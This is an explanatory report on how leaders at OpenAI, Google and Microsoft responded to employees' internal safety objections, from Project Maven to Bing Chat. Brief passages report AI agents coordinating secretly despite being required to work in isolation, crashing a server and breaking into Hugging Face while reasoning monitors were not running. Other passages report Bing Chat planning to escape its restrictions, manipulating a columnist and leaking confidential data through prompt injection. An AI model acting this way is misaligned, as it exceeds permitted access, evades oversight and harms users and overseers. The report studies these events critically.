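# How AI company leaders have responded to internal safety objections

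## How safety objections reach company leaders, and how to judge the response

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to find out what could go wrong, and many other employees notice problems too. Some of these people tell company leaders that a product is not ready, that security is weak or that a corporate change will reduce oversight. Since 2018, such disputes have become public at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, mostly through leaks, resignations and lawsuits. Leaders changed their plans in some cases and went ahead in others, and several of the people who objected no longer work at the company.

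A recent episode at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives some idea of how safety concerns pass from employees to decision-makers. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were leaving one another messages on an improvised message board, although each was supposed to work in isolation, but the team did not understand what this meant. On 27 June the company's incident responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed these events largely from the company's disclosures.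 The group does not know whether the board committee responsible for safety had heard of the earlier failures.

An internal safety objection is a concern about harm, security or oversight that an employee raises with colleagues with authority, a review body or the board. The June episode is a borderline case because the account includes a warning sign and a decision, but no employee who demands a halt and is refused.

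Accommodation means that leaders who receive an objection change the decision, wholly or partly, in the direction the objector asked for. Override means that they hear the objection and go ahead without the change, often citing iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems early so that developers and society learn from real use. Removal means that the company dismisses the objector, pushes them out or dissolves their team, whatever the motive. Resignation in protest, where the objector leaves by choice and gives the dispute as a reason, should be counted separately, because counting it as removal would blame leaders for departures they may have tried to prevent.

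Several of these labels can apply to one dispute. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who objected to a military contract, then lets the contract lapse a year later. The dismissal counts as a removal, but the lapse counts as an accommodation only if the objection contributed to it.

Real cases are harder to classify. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). She testified in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell learned in late 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team. The company let team members look for other jobs there, but she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She was not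 fired for dissent, but her exit was related to the company's decision to dissolve her team.

### Who can stop a release, and who can only advise

Most objections go first to a manager, who can change the team's own work and pass concerns up but seldom controls a launch. Human resources departments handle complaints about conduct and treatment. They can investigate but have no say over whether a model ships.

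Some companies add a dedicated reporting line. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for handling the most severe risks, any employee can report a suspected violation through a Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate the report. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the safety advice that leaders received, with limits for sensitive material. This second right matters because an employee who knows the advice can tell when leaders have overridden it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists "employee escalation" as a way to detect safety incidents, along with automated monitoring and user complaints, but none of the provisions described here lets an employee delay a launch.

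OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel that reviews models before release and recommends what to do. Staff first run automated tests and report on what the model can do. The group then judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, the group reads a second report, on safeguards, then recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones.

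The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. That person can therefore overrule an employee's objection even if the whole group supports it. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which, in the company's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

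The group still exists, but its review seems optional. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of 18 November, that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising the Preparedness Framework, which defines the group's role, after the company's Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability.

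At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can block a release. OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, the committee stays with the nonprofit that controls the company and can require safety measures up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

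Critics doubted that anyone would use such powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's sworn testimony the following May partly answers him. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but points out that nobody has published when or why the committee acted, and finds no public sign that its part-time members have their own staff. A part-time committee without its own staff depends heavily on what executives and employees choose to tell it.

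The third body, the Deployment Safety Board, is a panel that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review major model releases before deployment. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's October 2023 description of the process, in which a model's capabilities trigger a review before its first release or its deployment in other products. Campbell testified that GPT-4 went live in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". It is unclear whether the board still meets. OpenAI's 2025 decision-making rules give it no role, and neither does the passage on responsibilities in the 2026 framework.

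An open letter has no formal power, but it can work by making a decision more damaging to leaders' standing with customers, recruits, journalists and legislators. Employees who look outside the company for a body with formal authority may not find one. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "Power to stop" and "Protection for whistleblowers" among the gaps in AI regulation.

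### Four questions, and what counts as an answer

Judging a response to a safety objection requires knowing what the objector asked for, who had the authority to grant it, what changed afterwards, and what evidence connects the change to the objection. The wording of the request matters because leaders can grant a two-week delay outright, but not a better safety culture. Authority matters because a refusal by someone who lacked the power to agree is little evidence about the company's leaders.

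Kolter, the committee's chair, has said under oath that it twice delayed a release by asking for more time. The committee had the authority to insist. Nothing public establishes whether an engineer's warning prompted either request, so his testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release but almost no evidence about how leaders treat staff who object.

The answers are only as good as their sources, which differ a great deal in reliability. From strongest to weakest:

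1. Contemporaneous documents, such as emails, memos and minutes. Their writers did not yet know how the dispute would end.
2. Sworn testimony. A witness risks a perjury charge and faces cross-examination, though often years later and with a stake in the outcome.
3. Named accounts in interviews, essays or posts. The speaker puts a reputation behind the claim, and colleagues can contradict it.
4. Anonymous accounts in the press. The reporter may know the source well, but the reader cannot judge the source's position or motive.
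5. Company statements about the company's own motives. The party with the most to lose from a candid answer writes them.

This order is a default, and particular items can rank higher or lower. Sworn witnesses can contradict each other, for example. Josh Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI in 2018 and now its "chief futurist", testified about a company-wide meeting that Musk addressed as he was leaving the organisation. Musk said he was worried that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, might reach AGI first. Achiam thought that Musk was proposing a race and found the idea "obviously unsafe and reckless". After a tense exchange, he said, Musk called him a jackass in front of 50 or 60 people. Musk had testified that he never called anyone a jackass, but might have said "don't be a jackass".

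Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, described a trophy shaped like the back half of a donkey that colleagues made for Achiam in 2018. The trophy supports Achiam's account more strongly than his testimony does, since he holds millions of dollars in OpenAI shares. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported the same testimony, but this adds no independent evidence because both reports rely on the same witness. Musk was already leaving OpenAI, so he had little left to grant there, however he responded.

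Trial coverage also needs care because it includes lawyers' claims, which may not have been proved. One of Musk's lawyers contended that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. An expert witness then condemned that conduct. Piedmont Exedra made clear that the expert was assuming the lawyer's claims would be proved, so his opinion does not support the claim that the review never took place.

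Press reports and company statements often contradict each other. Constantin (2026) describes one case in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. The ranking cannot settle this, because a company knows its own organisation chart better than any newspaper does but also has reasons to describe a break-up as a reshuffle. Documents showing who did which work before and after July would help.

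Company statements deserve more weight when they hurt the company. For example, OpenAI admitted that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", referring to the Hugging Face attack. That admission is about as credible as evidence of the failure can be. Policy documents are also good evidence of what a company's rules were, though they are poor evidence that anyone followed them.

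### Why the order of events proves little

An employee who loses their job soon after raising a safety objection may not have been dismissed because of it, since companies often dismiss people for reasons unconnected with safety. Kolter put the number of people working on safety at OpenAI at about 200. If all of them objected in the same year, and the company dismissed 3% of its employees for ordinary reasons (an invented rate), six objectors would lose their jobs without any retaliation. The public would probably hear about those six and not about the other 194, which is one form of selection bias.

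It can be hard to tell whether a company dismissed an employee for raising a safety objection. The manager who made the decision may never have heard of the objection. An employee already in conflict with a manager may raise safety concerns partly because of that conflict, though the concerns may still be sound. Or the employee may have broken a confidentiality rule while objecting, which makes the offence hard to separate from the objection. None of this clears the company, because an employer who wants to get rid of a critic can usually find a rule the critic has broken.

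The evidence that a company punished an employee for objecting is stronger if the decision-maker knew of the objection, if the company did not punish other employees who did the same thing without objecting, or if its explanation changed over time. A poor performance review from before the objection would suggest that the company had another reason.

The same caution applies when leaders do what objectors wanted. In its November statement, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Eight days later, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic feared their companies' most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Neither account connects the employees' fears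 to the decision, and OpenAI may have held the model back because of its test results alone.

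## Google: military work, the Ethical AI team and the review of Bard, 2018 to 2023

Google employees who objected to a military contract in 2018 got a good part of what they asked for, but the company's specialists who warned about language models in 2020 and 2023 got much less.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department build AI to analyse drone footage, under a pilot programme called Project Maven. Employees wrote a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which IT-Online (2018) reprinted, asking Google to cancel the work and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They objected on moral grounds and also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to recruit.

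More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by April, when The New York Times reported on it, and the total later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. Leaders first tried to persuade employees. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a company-wide meeting, and the company called its work "non-offensive", according to the centre's *'The business of war'*. A spokesman said most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain itself. About 900 more signed afterwards, so the explanation evidently did not end the opposition.

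Some employees resigned. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, cited Gizmodo's report that they did so in protest. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* also relies on Gizmodo for its figure of "about a dozen", so the number comes from one outlet.

According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Google said it would not renew the contract, then announced seven principles for its AI work, which ruled out weapons and surveillance. It also set up the Advanced Technology Review Council, an internal panel of executives. Google gave its employees only part of what they had asked for. They had asked it to cancel the contract, but it only declined to renew it. They had also asked for a ban on warfare technology, but as Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing*,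 Google gave up AI weapons and said it would still work with the military. The protest probably prompted the new policy, since the policy closely matched the employees' requests. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also describes the principles as a response to the outcry.

Employees had asked in 2018 for a promise with no end date, but the ban lasted about six years and eight months. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that on 4 February 2025 Google removed a section of its principles that listed four "Applications we will not pursue", which had still been online on 30 January. When Love, Solon and Alba (2025) asked for comment for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, a spokesperson pointed them to a blog post which argued that "democracies should lead in AI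 development".

### Gebru, Mitchell and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru, known for research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition, signed an outside researchers' letter against Maven while she was interviewing for a job at Google. She joined in September 2018 and led the Ethical AI team with its founder, Margaret Mitchell. Members of the team noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, treated engineers as men. One of them spoke to an engineer on the project, and Google eventually stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to public figures and to media customers it had vetted, at some cost in revenue. These changes were accommodations too, though Simonite reports them only as background to a much more dramatic story.

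That story began with a paper about large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google's own model, BERT, already helped to run its search engine. In the published version, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether such models had become too big, and gave several reasons for worry:

- **Cost.** They cited an estimate that training one language model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people who suffer most from climate change are often those least likely to benefit from the models.
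- **Training data.** A very large sample of the internet is not a representative one. OpenAI built the data for its GPT-2 model from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. Developers who collect more text than they can document also cannot easily find out what biases it contains.
- **Research effort.** Work on beating language benchmarks takes time away from systems that might understand language, and from smaller, better-curated datasets.
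- **False fluency.** A model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning, hence "stochastic parrot". Readers find meaning in the result anyway, which makes it useful for deception, including extremist recruitment.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers budget for documentation, collect only as much data as they can document, and imagine how a project might fail before they start building it. The advice was meant for the whole field, but Gebru needed her managers' permission to publish it.

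Dean, who led Google's AI research, had known about the project since October 2020 and told Gebru he would learn from reading the paper. In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, ordered her to retract the paper or remove her name and her Google colleagues' names from it. By Gebru's account, Kacholia was vague about the reasons and gave her a week. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then received a document listing criticisms of the paper, with instructions to read it to her but not send it. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the document said the paper treated its subject "casually" and was too bleak about the technology. She wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise it.

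On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. The first, to Kacholia, offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave after she had time to make sure her team was stable. The second went to an internal mailing list for women and their allies in Google's AI research division, and Platformer printed it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it, Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn’t make a difference", accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested seeking outside pressure, for example from Congress.

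Kacholia replied the next night, refusing the conditions and writing that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru announced that Google had fired her, and told Fortune (2020) that it did so because of her email to the list. In tweets and interviews she also blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

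Both sides largely agree that Gebru offered to resign on certain conditions and at a later date, and that Google rejected the conditions and chose an earlier date. By the definitions used here that is a removal, whatever it was in employment law. Kacholia's only stated complaint about Gebru's conduct concerned the email to the list, which was mostly about diversity and the treatment of staff. So Google may have removed her for her warnings about language models, for her criticism of the company as an employer, or for both. Simonite could not find out who had decided to block the paper.

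Dean's reasons for blocking the paper have not held up well. He said it ignored newer research on efficiency and reducing bias, and that its authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft, including some to the kind of work Dean said was missing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Gebru's team wrote that many papers were approved without meeting the two-week rule, according to The Verge Today (2020). Authors can usually add missing citations in a revision, and Gebru had offered to discuss revising the paper. Reviewers for an academic conference later accepted it. None of the four authors on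 the published version lists a Google affiliation, and one appears under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

By 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outside supporters had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The Ethical AI team sent Pichai its own demands, including an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. Pichai had already written to all staff on 9 December. He apologised that the episode had "seeded doubts" and promised to review how it happened. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* noted that he did not call her exit either a firing or a resignation. Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) reported that the message made critics angrier.

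Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February for "multiple violations" of its conduct and security rules, including taking confidential business documents. According to sources inside Google, she had written a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory, because she believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal. Her lawyers said that Google fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. If she did copy company files, she probably broke a rule while gathering evidence for a complaint. Google has not said how it treated other employees who copied files but made no complaint, which would help in judging why it fired her.

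The review of Gebru's exit ended at about the same time. NDTV reported that Dean apologised for how he had handled her exit, and that Google said it would judge executives partly on workforce diversity and hire more human resources staff. Google did not reinstate Gebru. It put Marian Croak, an executive who had taken an interest in the paper, in charge of its responsible AI teams, and she promised to double the number of people working on AI ethics. Dean also told researchers to expect firmer guidance on the company's goals. A Google source told Simonite this meant lawyers and product teams would have more say over papers on sensitive or commercial topics. Gebru had asked for authors to know who was judging their work, so this was closer to the opposite of her request than to a compromise. Around the same time, another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had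 altered one of his papers to play down the problems it reported.

### The review of Bard

In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena but decided that it was too risky to release, according to three people quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Google became less cautious after ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the Advanced Technology Review Council, the panel created after Maven, and said that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Some executives at the meeting said that they would maintain safety standards. Jen Gennai directed the Responsible Innovation group, whose job was to uphold the AI Principles. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she told her staff that Walker's message was "What are your concerns? Let’s get in line." The recording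 is weaker evidence of what Walker said than of what Gennai told her staff.

That December Gennai also told her group to expect compromises. Google scored products on their readiness for release. She said child safety still had to reach 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", meaning the reduction of bias.

Employees who tested the chatbot Bard before its launch criticized it harshly. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on screenshots of the testers' discussion, reports that one called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its scuba-diving advice could kill. In February an employee wrote to an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people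 saw the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were often wrong.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk assessment that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that she had overruled her team's assessment. Its sources may be the same people, so the two reports may not be independent. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, about six weeks after Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot.

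Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed "the resulting analysis" to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with disclaimers and more guardrails.

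Her account is compatible with much of the anonymous one. She could have added some risks, softened the description of others and deleted the recommendation in the same draft. If reviewers were not supposed to make a recommendation, that would be a reason to remove it. The two accounts conflict directly over the severity of the risks, and only a comparison of the two versions of the document could resolve that.

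Senior leaders overrode the objection if they knew what the reviewers had recommended. If they saw only Gennai's version, then she overrode it, and they may never have learned that the people assigned to assess Bard wanted to stop it. Google said that it released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the objections had some effect, but the objectors had asked Google not to launch Bard yet.

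Some employees thought Google had checked Bard properly and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots. Others who worked on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become pointless, and that managers had told them not to get in the way of new AI tools. Neither report says that Google punished the two reviewers. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a researcher who had clashed with Google over a paper on the security and privacy risks of large models, resigned in early 2023 and cited "research censorship" as one reason.

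### Why Maven turned out differently

The size of the protests does not explain much of the difference in outcome. Over 2,600 employees signed the letter supporting Gebru in under two weeks, not far short of the number who had signed the Maven petition when it first made the news, but she did not get her job back. Maven was easier for leaders to concede because they could decline to renew the contract without disowning any decision they had already made. Reinstating Gebru would have meant reversing a dismissal that Dean had defended in writing to the whole research division.

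The business stakes also differed. Maven was a pilot project for one customer, while language models were becoming central to Google's search engine. A Google employee who knew the research review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. The face-recognition limits are a partial exception because Google gave up some revenue, but it had much less to lose there. Three disputes are too few to show how much of the difference came from money and how much from the ease of backing down.

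The route each objection took probably mattered as well. The Maven employees wrote directly to Pichai, and their request was public. Gebru sent her conditions to the executive who had ordered the retraction. The Bard reviewers, who had the most formal role in these disputes, submitted their assessment to a manager who could rewrite it before senior leaders saw it.

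## Microsoft: Bing Chat, the ethics team and Copilot Designer

Before Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot in February 2023, it tested a version on users in India without the safety review it had agreed on with OpenAI, and it shrank the team that thought through the harms of products built on OpenAI's models. A year after the announcement, one of its engineers wrote to the US government about its image generator. In the two disputes where an employee clearly asked leaders to stop or reverse something, the leaders refused. The India tests are harder to classify because Microsoft skipped the review at which someone should have objected.

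### The tests in India

Bing Chat, which Microsoft developed under the code name Sydney, used an OpenAI model to answer questions in conversation. By late November 2022, more than two months before the launch in the West, testers in India were complaining about it on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. Futurism reported the complaints after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out the posts. When a tester named Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots of a hostile exchange, the chatbot replied, "That is a futile and desperate attempt. You are either delusional ..." (Fortune, 2023).

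Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. Semafor thought this fell short of transparency, one of Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. A spokesperson later seemed to confirm to Futurism that Microsoft had run earlier tests, but the public did not learn for more than a year which model it had used and whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved it.

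Those details came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division. He told New York Times columnist Roose (2024) that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

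Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. After the article was published, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw now said Bing had run "a small flight" (a trial on some of its users) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

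Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and a denial from the company that ran the tests would make most readers doubt it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, since this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and Microsoft denied it. That reading was fair at the time, but it was wrong. Microsoft later withdrew the denial, though it still appears in some places, such as NZ Herald's copy of the first version of the Times story, in which Microsoft disputes everything.

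Microsoft's admission, made against its own interest, establishes that the tests used an early GPT-4 and that nobody on the safety board had reviewed them first. Kokotajlo also claimed that the board learned of the strange behaviour and let the rollout continue. The later approval is consistent with this, but the admission does not establish it.

The admission also changes how to read Microsoft's 2023 statement to the British government that it and OpenAI had set up the board's pre-release reviews in 2021 and had used them on several models, including GPT-4. The claim about GPT-4 is accurate if an approval after the fact counts as a review, but a reader would naturally have assumed that the review came before members of the public started using the model.

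Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, later reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. It also reported that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time. Both claims can be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership. The summary may not be fully reliable, because it dates Microsoft's admission to after the New Yorker article, although the Times had reported it in 2024. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", though it later became one of the OpenAI board's grievances against Altman.

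If OpenAI staff advised against the test, Microsoft overrode its partner. If they did not, there was no override in the sense used here, because Microsoft's leaders had no objection to hear. That would be hardly better, because a review gives people a set time to object and requires someone to answer them, and an approval issued after the test has begun does neither. Rosie Campbell's concern in her testimony was also the missing review.

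### The launch of Bing Chat

OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft a second warning in early 2023. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, OpenAI warned of "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI’s technology without training it more" and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly. Several other outlets carried the story, but all relied on the Journal, which Neowin noted did not name its sources.

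It is also unclear how hard OpenAI pressed the point. A photograph in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023) shows Altman at Microsoft on 7 February, discussing the new version of Bing. OpenAI's people may have lost the argument, and Altman went along with the decision. Or the warning may have been advice from engineers that OpenAI's leaders never turned into a demand.

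Some people inside Microsoft also wanted to wait, mainly for business reasons. According to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*, which also draws on the Journal, they feared that ChatGPT's success would overshadow Bing and wanted to learn from how customers used ChatGPT before entering the market. Waiting would have given Microsoft more time to fix the chatbot.

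The business argument for launching was stronger. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of search market share it took from Google would be worth $2 billion in annual revenue, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft had also invested $11 billion in OpenAI.

After the launch, Bing Chat argued with users, generated plans to escape its restrictions and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The columnist was Roose, who reported on the India tests the following year. The chatbot was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a model ignore its developer's instructions, and users got it to reveal confidential company information.

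Bing Chat tended to go wrong in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each one to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months* reported in February. It also capped each user's daily turns, and later relaxed both limits. The caps made the product safer, but they did little to accommodate OpenAI, which had reportedly asked for more training and a slower rollout. Microsoft imposed them only after users had published their strange conversations.

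Microsoft executives defended the launch as a form of testing. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that his exchange with the chatbot was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having" and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios that month, "You have to get it out and test it with people," according to *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

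Scott may well have been right that lab testing would not have revealed the behaviour. The complaints from India also came from users, and Microsoft's engineers might never have had the conversations that Gupta and Roose had. But this defence of iterative deployment only works if a company uses what it learns from a small release before starting a bigger one. Microsoft had complaints about similar behaviour on its own forum in November, and the behaviour was still there in February. Perhaps nobody with authority over the launch read the forum, or they read it and thought the problem was tolerable.

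There is a case for tolerating it. Microsoft first opened the February version to a limited group, reacted quickly when things went wrong, and suffered mostly embarrassment. But Microsoft did not need to skip the safety board in India to do this, since a board that favoured testing in public could have approved a small trial in advance.

### The Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team specialised in anticipating such problems. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. According to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, it belonged to the Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services. Its job was to apply Microsoft's general AI principles, which came from the separate Office of Responsible AI, to decisions about particular products. One former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the principles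 and not know how they applied, so the team showed them, and wrote rules "in areas where there were none". The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, were enough to produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team thought few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. The team called this ownership "ethically suspect" where the system had reproduced someone else's work.

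The team combined a moral argument with one about the brand, as the Google employees who opposed Project Maven had done. It warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's reputation as well as the artists' own. It suggested remedies including blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal and launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that its responsible AI staff had done further work. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft could have rejected the two proposals and made other changes. Microsoft's reply, as Platformer reported it, did not specify the changes, so it is unclear whether the company partly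 accommodated the memo. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, for allegedly training its system on more than 12 million Getty pictures without permission. The lawsuit showed that the team had identified a real source of conflict, though it did not involve Microsoft or settle the legal question.

In the month that Bing Image Creator launched, a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. Most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision to the team. He said that the pressure from Scott and from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high", and that because of it much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation.

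One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always cared about how Microsoft affected society and that the negative effects had been significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied. He said that the pressures had not changed and that the employee did not have his view of them.

This is an unusually clear case of an executive overriding an internal objection. The employee asked him for something specific that he appeared to have the power to grant, and he refused and explained why. The recording is excellent evidence of what Montgomery said, but weaker evidence of what Scott and Nadella had told him. Middle managers sometimes blame their bosses for unpopular decisions, and neither man speaks in the passages that Platformer published. There is also no sign that they ordered him to break up this specific team. They may have asked only for speed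 and left the method to him.

Montgomery also promised that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. He said more of the work would go to people inside the product teams and less to a central group. One reasonable argument for this is that an ethicist who sits with the engineers may hear about a feature before its design is fixed. But that ethicist may also report to a manager whose main task is to ship the feature. The remaining members of Ethics and Society said they struggled to carry out their plans with so few people.

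About five months later, on 6 March 2023, Microsoft called them to a video meeting for a "business critical update" and told them it was eliminating the team after all. The decision was part of company-wide layoffs of 10,000 employees. It came about a month after Bing Chat launched, while the team was working on the risks of adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's products. One employee told Platformer that the decision endangered both the company and the public.

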